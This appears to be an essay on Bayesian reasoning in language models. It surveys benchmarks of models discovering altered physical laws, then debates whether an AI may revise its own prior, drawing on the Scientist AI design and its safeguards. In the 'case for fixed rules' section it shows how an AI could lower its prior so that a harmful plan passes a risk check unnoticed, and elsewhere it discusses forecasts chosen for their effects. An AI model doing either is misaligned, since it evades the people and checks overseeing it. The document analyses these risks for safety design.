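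The model wrote down the credences in this record rather than calculating them from Bayes' theorem. Updating them also contributed less to performance than proposing and comparing several new hypotheses. When Yu and colleagues removed the method's components one after another, performance fell by 3.2 percentage points when they dropped the updates and by 6.8 when they dropped the proposal and comparison step. These figures may depend on the order of removal, but they are consistent with a limit of conditionalisation, which cannot raise the credence of a law that nobody has thought of.

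*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in worlds of moving particles, where forces may periodically reverse, come from invisible particles, or act through extra dimensions. To pass, a model must predict new motions accurately and explain the law in words. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 11 models, passed 26% of the 22 worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but extra experiments improved its understanding little. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. One attempt to identify a force that changed over time failed because the model had measured at too few times to detect the change.

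Both sets of tests included a hint that there was a law to find, and the second also included a hint that it might differ from ours. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, removed these hints. They put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and prompted them to explore. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law. In one, a force constantly drives a red ball north, except for a short time after someone pushes or throws an object. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none.

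The strict standard required the model to state the law correctly and support every claim with experiments. Claude Opus 5 also found the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. GPT-6 Astra's better runs illustrate what the standard requires. After a red and a blue ball collided, each had the other's colour. There were two possible explanations: the balls exchange colours, or each one flips between red and blue. The model then collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls exchange colours and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which had a likelihood of 1 under exchange and 0 under flipping, so this single observation was enough to decide between the two.

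Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue, raised its success rate to 28.6%. Raising the limit on its actions from 100 to 500 did not help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Besides missing altered laws, the models sometimes reported them where there were none. In a room with ordinary physics, 36% of their reports claimed altered laws or gave unsupported explanations. One model decided that a grey tile had low friction because a ball rolled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push. A higher prior for altered laws would lead to fewer missed anomalies but more false alarms like this one.

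### Whether knowing the real laws gets in the way

In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested models on real laws and altered versions of them. They used 20 classic laws, plus 24 relations that the models were unlikely to have memorised, taken from papers published between April and September 2026. In one test, nine models each received a fixed set of observations from four experiments and had to find the exact formula.

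| Source of the law | Success on the real law | Success on the altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic physics | 58.6% | 0% |
| Recent papers | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiarity with a law becomes a burden when the law changes. The first row alone is weak evidence for this. Models can recall a classic law, but four experiments may refute it without identifying its replacement, so even an ideal Bayesian would often fail to find the altered law. The second column is more suggestive, since models did worst on altered versions of the laws they knew best. But the researchers used different procedures to alter the two groups of laws, and one set of changes may have been harder to detect.

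Other evidence suggests that remembering a law neither helps nor hinders models in finding the part that has changed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, created 118 altered laws, in many cases by adding a term to a published formula. They first tested which published formulas 14 models could write down given only a list of the variables. When all the models knew a formula, they recovered its published part in 92% of attempts, compared with 61% when none did. But they recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13% of attempts, whether or not they knew the original. For example, all 14 models found the familiar part of an altered law about how light dims as it passes through a substance, but none found the whole law.

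The best model, GPT-6, recovered the complete law in 42% of the tasks. With partial credit, it scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%.

Knowledge of real physics interferes most visibly when the altered law conflicts with everyday mechanics. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described a world in which force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Three models had to work out rules from a list of observations, state them precisely, and use them to predict new cases. They succeeded in 6 of 15 runs in this world, 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in an invented world covering four areas of physics. In the invented world, they nearly always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they had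 reverted to the ordinary formula. When asked to review their own work, they missed the error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one.

These models can state a new rule and still calculate with the old one. A Bayesian who had ruled out the old formula could not go back to it, so this behavior suggests that no single set of credences guides everything the models do.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

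A learner can also predict well in one world without learning anything that would help it in another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on the motions of planets. They reasoned that how a network extrapolates from a small amount of new data shows what it has learned, so one that had learned Newton's mechanics should tend to extrapolate in line with the forces that Newton's law implies. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network predicted orbits very accurately but had not learned gravitational forces, even after training on 20 billion pieces of data. In similar tests with the board game Othello, networks tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next.

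This failure is understandable, since a table of orbital shapes and a law of force make the same predictions about the planets in the training data. But if gravity weakened as 1/r^1.5, planets would generally no longer follow closed ellipses. Someone who knew the law of force could predict the new orbits by changing one exponent, but a person with only the table would have to work them out from new observations.

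### Whether language models follow Bayes' theorem

Researchers can test a model for coherence by asking separately for its credences in A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths ran such checks in 2024 and found that language models often fail them.

Tests of updating have given mixed results. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes gave models exchangeable data and found that they violated a consequence of conditionalisation, which is that a reasoner's present credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models shown coin flips started with biased priors but then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. The two findings are compatible, because a model can approach the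 right answer about a coin without being consistent at every step.

Training can bring models closer to the theorem. In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer from earlier choices. The models updated poorly until the researchers trained them to imitate a Bayesian program's guesses, including the uncertain early ones. The improvement carried over to other tasks. However, the program already had a suitable hypothesis space, which assumed that a fixed set of preferences guided the user's choices. Imitating it teaches a model to weigh the hypotheses it has, but doesn't teach it to detect when the true hypothesis is missing.

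### Simple functions and simple physics

Neural networks, the adjustable functions inside these models, also depend on the world in a more basic way. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), asked how networks of practical size can succeed when possible functions so greatly outnumber networks. As *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts, n yes-or-no inputs allow 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions. Describing a typical one takes at least 2ⁿ bits, which for n above 260 exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Networks succeed because the functions people care about are a tiny, unusual fraction of the possible ones.

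Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick attributed this to physics. In our world, the formula for a system's energy usually contains only low powers of a few quantities at a time (it is of low order), things directly affect only what is near them (it is local), and the same law applies everywhere (it is symmetric). The effect is easy to calculate for a square grid of 1,024 cells, each on or off:

| What is known about the energy | Numbers needed to specify it |
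|---|---|
| Nothing | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ |
| It depends only on single cells and pairs of cells | 524,801 |
| Only neighbouring pairs matter | 3,009 |
| All cells are alike, and so are all neighbouring pairs | 3 |

A world without these features could still have exact, permanent laws, but no network could store a typical law of this kind, even for a small grid.

This explains how a small network can represent our physics, but not how training finds the right function. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* considers the second question more interesting, because a network that recognises dogs has to get from individual pixels to something as large as a dog.

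Part of the answer may be that networks favour simple functions before they have seen any data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues treated a network with random settings as a Bayesian prior over functions, in which simple functions are far more common than complex ones. For problems with yes-or-no inputs, they combined this prior with a measure of how well each function fitted the data, and accurately predicted which functions ordinary training would find. They also altered the prior by changing how the network was set up, and concluded that networks need both structured data and the right strength of preference for simplicity to succeed.

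This preference does not suit every kind of data, even on Earth. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces it to the standard switching function inside networks. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), that work found the function nearly ideal for recognising images but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* also notes that nobody has yet proved that the simpler of two models that fit the data predicts better. Such a proof would have to assume something about the data, since the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a proof that holds for all possible data.

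Researchers can also measure a model's preference for simplicity directly. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the start of a straight line or a wave. The test compares two continuations, one that carries on the pattern and one that adds extra waves, and varies how many bits the extra waves take to describe. A model that favours the plain continuation has a strong simplicity bias, which would make its predictions worse in a world where extra waves regularly appeared.

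### What the altered worlds had in common

All the altered worlds in these experiments followed regular laws. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the law stayed fixed throughout each run, and the reversing force in *DiscoverPhysics* followed a timetable that a model could learn. Such regularity is hard to avoid, because in a world of fair coin flips no method could score better than any other, and the experiment would have nothing to measure. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a learner could discover that its world had no laws.

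People also designed the worlds, and they chose laws that people find reasonable. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their physics is unusual but "designed by us". Huang and colleagues had language models propose altered laws, and a judge then selected among them partly for simplicity and physical plausibility. A learner that prefers simple laws has an advantage in such a test, so its success is not evidence that preferring simplicity works in worlds nobody selected. None of these tests used a grue-like law, which looks simple only in a vocabulary the designers do not share.

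The altered rules never applied to the learners. Dubey and colleagues' players had reliable memories and could control their hands, and the language models ran on chips that follow ordinary physics. These experiments can test whether a learner gives up a mistaken belief about falling objects, but not whether it could reason in a world where the altered law also affected its memory.

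## Whether an artificial reasoner should be able to revise its rules

People who build an artificial reasoner for a world they don't fully understand have to decide which parts of its reasoning it may change. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a book about advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates Bayesian reasoning with sand spread evenly over a large sheet of paper. The sheet is divided into areas, one for each possible world, with larger areas for simpler worlds. The share of sand on an area is the credence in that world. When an observation rules out some worlds, the reasoner removes the sand from their areas and spreads it over the areas that remain.

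A reasoner could revise:

- its beliefs, by moving sand between areas
- its hypothesis space and prior, by redrawing the areas or adding paper
- its updating rule, by moving the sand in some way other than conditionalisation

Every Bayesian revises beliefs, but people disagree about whether an AI should also be able to change its prior and its updating rule, and about who should have final authority over such changes.

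### How far ordinary updating reaches

Suppose a regularity holds 100 times and then fails five times in a row. A reasoner considers two explanations. Either one unknown success rate applied throughout, or the rate changed to a new, unrelated one after exactly 100 trials. Before seeing any results, the reasoner treats all values of each rate as equally likely and gives the change a probability of 1/1000.

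With a constant rate, the probability of this record is 100!5!/106!, or about 1 in 10.2 billion, by the formula from the urn examples. With a change, it is 1/101 for the successes times 1/6 for the failures, or 1 in 606. The evidence favours the change by a factor of about 17 million, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into about 17,000 to 1. Laplace's rule then gives the next trial a 6/7 chance of failing, because only the five trials since the change count.

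| Failures after 100 successes | Odds on a change | Credence in another failure | The same credence for a reasoner who never considered a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 46 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 957 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 17,000 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The reasoner could reach nearly the same conclusion without guessing the date of the change in advance. They could give a credence of 1/1000 to a change at each of the first 105 points and keep the remaining credence, almost 0.9, in a constant rate. They would have no warning before the first failure, but they don't need to abandon Bayesian rules when a law changes if their prior allowed for the change.

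### What updating cannot reach

The reasoner in the last column would need 100 failures in a row before their credence in another failure reached 1/2. Under their model, the probability of five straight failures after 100 successes was about 1 in 100 million, yet conditionalisation includes no step for detecting that the model may be wrong. It compares the hypotheses with one another and rescales the results to add up to 1, even if all of them predicted the failures badly.

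A statistician who saw such a result would suspect that the model was wrong and look for another. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians work this way, and that this kind of model checking is not itself a Bayesian update.

Bayesian updating cannot raise a credence of zero, but a reasoner can easily fix this by assigning the hypothesis any positive credence. Updating also cannot assess a hypothesis nobody has thought of, because someone has to invent the hypothesis before its likelihood can be calculated. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, inventing hypotheses helped the language models more than updating did.

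### The case for fixed rules

If an AI's prior and updating rule are fixed, its data determine every credence it should have, and anyone with the same data and enough computing power can check its answers. An AI that can rewrite its prior can reach almost any conclusion from the same data. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if a plan is harmful as if it is safe, and the AI may proceed only if its credence in harm is below 0.01. With a prior of 0.1 for harm, its credence becomes 0.53 and it must stop. If it first lowers the prior to 0.0005, its credence becomes 0.005 and it may proceed. An inspector who checked only its updating would find no mistake in either case.

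An AI would also have to judge any new rule by its current one. After ten red balls, the counter-inductive reasoner has a credence of 1/12 that the next is red, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12. The counter-inductive reasoner expects a Brier score of 0.15 from its own forecast and 1.54 from Laplace's, where lower is better. A reasoner using Laplace's rule expects 0.15 from Laplace's forecast and 1.54 from the counter-inductive one. Every coherent reasoner expects its own credences to score best on this measure. An AI free to adopt whichever forecasts it expected to be most accurate would therefore keep its current ones, even if they were bad.

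This shows that an AI with a bad rule needs more than permission to revise it. But preventing revision doesn't make a rule good either, and it puts a heavy burden on the people who choose the rule.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have designed Scientist AI, a system in which nearly all the rules are fixed. They proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting on the world. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

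Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their prior covers a vast class of causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact depends on others. Every model gets some credence, and they suggest giving exponentially less to models with longer descriptions. Training then pushes the Predictor towards the posterior for a fixed set of data.

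| Part of the system | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|
| Credence in a statement | The Predictor, when a question supplies new context |
| The data | People, who can add records for a later training run |
| The prior and the class of models | People, by redesigning the system |
| The goal of matching the posterior | People, by redesigning the system |
| The definition of harm, and how much risk to accept | People |
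| Which answers to release | Separate code, using written criteria that people can audit |

Besides serving accuracy, the fixed prior is meant to keep the AI from choosing answers for their effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the AI has no room to do this if each question has a single correct probability. In practice, a neural network only approximates that probability, so some room remains. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call consequence-invariance, which is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does.

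The design also restricts what counts as evidence. Measurements and proven theorems enter the data as facts, while almost everything else enters as a record that someone said something. The Predictor therefore learns from a Flat Earth Society web page that the society made a claim, and must infer separately whether the claim is true.

Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

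The main result of the 2026 paper is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail. The paper groups all possible Predictors by how far they are from the correct posterior. The chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

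Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor overseeing a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, and they say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. One flaw in a network could cause thousands of related errors, so how reassuring the theorem is depends on the estimates people put into it.

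Unfamiliar physics would cause a problem with the prior, because the argument for accuracy requires the prior's class of models to contain at least one that is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement on the grounds that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. A world with a device that solved the halting problem would violate the requirement, because no program can reproduce everything such a device does. The Predictor could still be honest in their sense, meaning that it approximates the posterior, but the posterior could be wrong.

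The safety theorem would not reveal this, because it uses the same posterior to measure danger. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the Predictor averages them and reports a substantial risk, an advantage over systems that settle on one theory. But the average leaves out any theory outside the class. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the choice of language for theories matters, and that it is an open question whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough between theories.

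Scientist AI is still at an early stage. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its safety case as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Nobody knows how closely a real Predictor would follow the design until someone trains and tests one.

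### The case for revision

Dai objected that the AI that rejected the halting box could never realise its prior was wrong. Someone replied that "realising" this makes no sense for a Bayesian, because the prior already determines how every belief will change. That is correct, but it supports Dai's point, because people can realise their priors are wrong and would want an AI to be able to do so too. Yudkowsky, who had defended the Solomonoff prior as a predictor, later allowed that an AI that reasoned with logical statements might make better decisions in an uncomputable world, though not better predictions of what it would observe.

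Dai also argues that updating itself is sometimes a mistake. Vladimir Nesov devised a case that supports this. A reliable predictor of your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average. After you see tails, paying can only lose you $100. An AI that could choose its rules before the toss would choose to ignore the result when deciding whether to pay.

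This example is a weaker objection to conditionalisation than it appears. The AI should still believe that the coin landed tails, so conditionalisation gives the right credence. The AI would instead want to change how it uses credences to make decisions, and a system that only makes predictions doesn't face that choice.

Bostrom is more worried about a small flaw in an AI's epistemology, the principles by which it evaluates hypotheses, than about a large one. An AI with hopeless principles would not be capable of much, but one that reasoned well about nearly everything could be very powerful and still be wrongly certain about something crucial. One of his examples is an AI that assigns zero prior probability to the universe being infinite, and so dismisses any amount of astronomical evidence that it is.

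Bostrom doubts that people will settle the foundations of epistemology before they build such an AI. He suggests giving it the same basic principles that people use and letting it create and revise the less basic ones. He is fairly hopeful that AIs with different starting points would end up with similar beliefs, because enough evidence can overcome moderate differences between priors. Evidence can overcome a prior of one in a million but not a prior of zero, so this argument doesn't apply to his own examples.

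Nobody can examine their own reasoning from outside, since even a decision to trust a computer's judgement is one's own. Yudkowsky recommends examining one's basic principles anyway, with the full power of one's current mind, and changing whatever fails. People who lose their religion, he observes, start from their existing beliefs rather than emptying their minds first. While still believing, they notice that their prayers go unanswered, and their doubts grow from there.

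Yudkowsky accepts that this reasoning is circular. To show why some circular arguments are worthless, he imagines a sheet of paper that says everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing about helium affected what someone wrote on it. Natural selection and experience, by contrast, provided many opportunities for the world to affect how brains work. It is worth looking for an explanation of how the world shaped a reasoner because such an explanation can fail.

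A mind whose principles are mostly good can gradually find its errors by testing one belief at a time while relying on the rest. A counter-inductive reasoner, which expects past patterns to fail, could use the same method and would approve of its own rules. Natural selection would not prevent an AI from reasoning this way, because engineers can build one that has never had to survive anything.

### Designs in between

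Several designs let a reasoner recover from a bad hypothesis space without letting it rewrite its rules at will.

The simplest approach is to reserve some credence for "none of the above". The physicist Abner Shimony discussed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970. But the catch-all makes no predictions, so it has no obvious likelihood. Suppose a reasoner who expects a constant rate assigns the catch-all 1% credence and treats it as predicting each outcome with probability one half. After 100 successes and five failures, the odds are about 4 × 10²³ to 1 against the catch-all, because the successes reduced its probability almost to zero.

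The reserve works much better if the reasoner restores it to 1% after the hundredth success. The five failures then bring the odds to about 32,000 to 1 in favour of "none of the above". This clearly signals a problem, but the reasoner's credence in another failure is only 1/2, because the reserve contains no theory of what went wrong. Restoring the reserve also departs from conditionalisation, unless the reasoner believed all along that the law might stop holding at any moment.

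When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner has to give it some credence and lower its credences in the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old credences should keep the same ratios to each other. For example, if the new hypothesis gets 0.1, credences of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.54 and 0.36. Their principle doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get.

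The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked on a different problem: conditionalisation requires certainty about the evidence. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 1/2 that stones always fall and 1/2 that each stone falls with chance 1/2. In thick fog, they see a stone that seems to rise. If they conditionalise on "it rose", their credence that stones always fall drops to zero permanently. Jeffrey's rule lets the experience raise their credence that the stone rose to, say, 0.8. Their credence that stones always fall is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.13, and it increases to 2/3 if they later learn that the stone fell.

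Jeffrey called his general outlook radical probabilism, the view that a reasoner need not be certain of any evidence. But no rule determines that the fog should lead to 0.8 rather than 0.6, so nobody else can check the calculation from the start. Scientist AI handles many such cases differently, by recording what a source reported instead of taking the report as true. Others can then check the evidence, but someone has to decide which measurements to accept as facts.

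Radical probabilism doesn't restore hypotheses that a reasoner has ruled out completely. It normally still requires a reasoner's present credence to equal the expected value of their later credence. Since no credence can be negative, a reasoner whose credence is zero must expect it to stay at zero.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets a reasoner keep learning about statements it could in principle work out. An ordinary Bayesian must be certain of every logical truth from the start. A logical inductor instead uses prices in a simulated market as its credences, with more computer programs joining as traders over time. It sets the prices so that no trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits. For example, before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, the inductor's credence that the digit is 7 should be close to 1/10, unless some fast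 program can find a pattern.

A logical inductor's credence in a statement that its axioms don't refute never approaches zero. It can therefore keep some credence in the hypothesis that a halting box is right about every program, which a prior over sequences of observations cannot express. However, its credences may be incoherent at any particular time, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The known algorithm is far too slow to use.

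Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every even-numbered stone falls and leave the behavior of the odd-numbered ones open. The agent represents this hypothesis as the set of all probability distributions that fit it, and chooses the action with the best worst case. It would pay almost 1 for a bet that returns 1 if the next even-numbered stone falls, and nothing for a bet either way on an odd-numbered one. It can therefore exploit a regularity in a world whose full laws it could never represent.

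The agent needs at least one of its partial descriptions to be true, and it turns down many good bets because it is cautious. To stick to its plans, it must also keep track of what it could have gained in cases that didn't happen, so its updated beliefs depend partly on its goals. That dependence is hard to combine with Scientist AI, which relies on keeping goals out of beliefs.

| Design | What it can recover from | What it gives up |
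|---|---|---|
| A reserve for "none of the above" | A list of hypotheses that all fail | Definite predictions after the alarm |
| Radical probabilism | Evidence accepted by mistake | A calculation that others can check from the start |
| Logical induction | Ignorance of what its own assumptions imply | Coherence at each moment, and practical speed |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A world too complex to describe in full | Single credences, and beliefs that are independent of goals |

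### Who should approve a revision, and by what test

Actual accuracy is a better test of a rule than expected accuracy, because every coherent reasoner expects its own rule to do best. Over ten red balls in a row, Laplace's forecasts have a total Brier score of 1.1 and the counter-inductive forecasts have 13.0, where lower is better. The counter-inductive reasoner would take its poor record as a reason to expect success, so people have to decide in advance that better scores count in a rule's favour. That decision is itself inductive, and meta-induction can justify it only for choosing among the available methods.

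A new hypothesis should also get no credit for fitting the data that inspired it, since anyone can invent a theory to fit a surprise. If someone proposes a change of law only after seeing the five failures, a fair test starts with the next trial. Three more failures would favour the change over a constant rate by about 2,500 to 1, which is convincing even without the original five. A hypothesis whose predictions differ from its rivals' only after noon tomorrow can't be tested this way today, so the judges have to rely on simplicity.

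An AI that only makes predictions risks little by trying out a new hypothesis. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures implies that moving 1% of the credence to the new hypothesis can worsen the AI's total loss by at most 0.015 bits, however long it runs. If the hypothesis is right, the AI will do at most 6.6 bits worse than a reasoner that believed it from the start. The risk is greater when actions depend on the AI's credences. A 1% credence in a theory that every answer leads to disaster could make a guardrail withhold every answer, so the approval process should be stricter for hypotheses about harm.

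People are the obvious choice to approve revisions, but they can abuse that power. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could engineer the prior or the data so that an honest Predictor steered events towards harm, but they exclude this risk from their safety argument. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with other, partly independent controls. Two checks that each miss one bad revision in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if a gap in the prior they rely on causes both to miss the same ones.

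Bostrom suggests a further safeguard that he calls ratification, in which people see a prediction of what a finished AI would do before they let it act. People could review a proposed prior in the same way, by running it alongside the old one and seeing where the answers differ. This would work for a few revisions a year, but not for thousands a day or for differences too subtle for the reviewers to notice.

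Some choices remain even after everyone has approved the prior. If a forecast of a bank run would cause a run and a forecast of calm would prevent one, either forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues have code outside the Predictor break such ties, using criteria that people write beforehand. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a tie-break "with no discretion in it", which would remove one way for a preference to affect the choice.

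An artificial reasoner should change its updating rule only as a last resort. Every rule for making coherent forecasts from a record has a matching prior over sequences, so if a rival rule keeps predicting better, the reasoner can adopt the rival's prior and continue conditionalising. The exceptions are reasoners that are uncertain what they observed, can't trust their memories, or lack time to work out what their assumptions imply.
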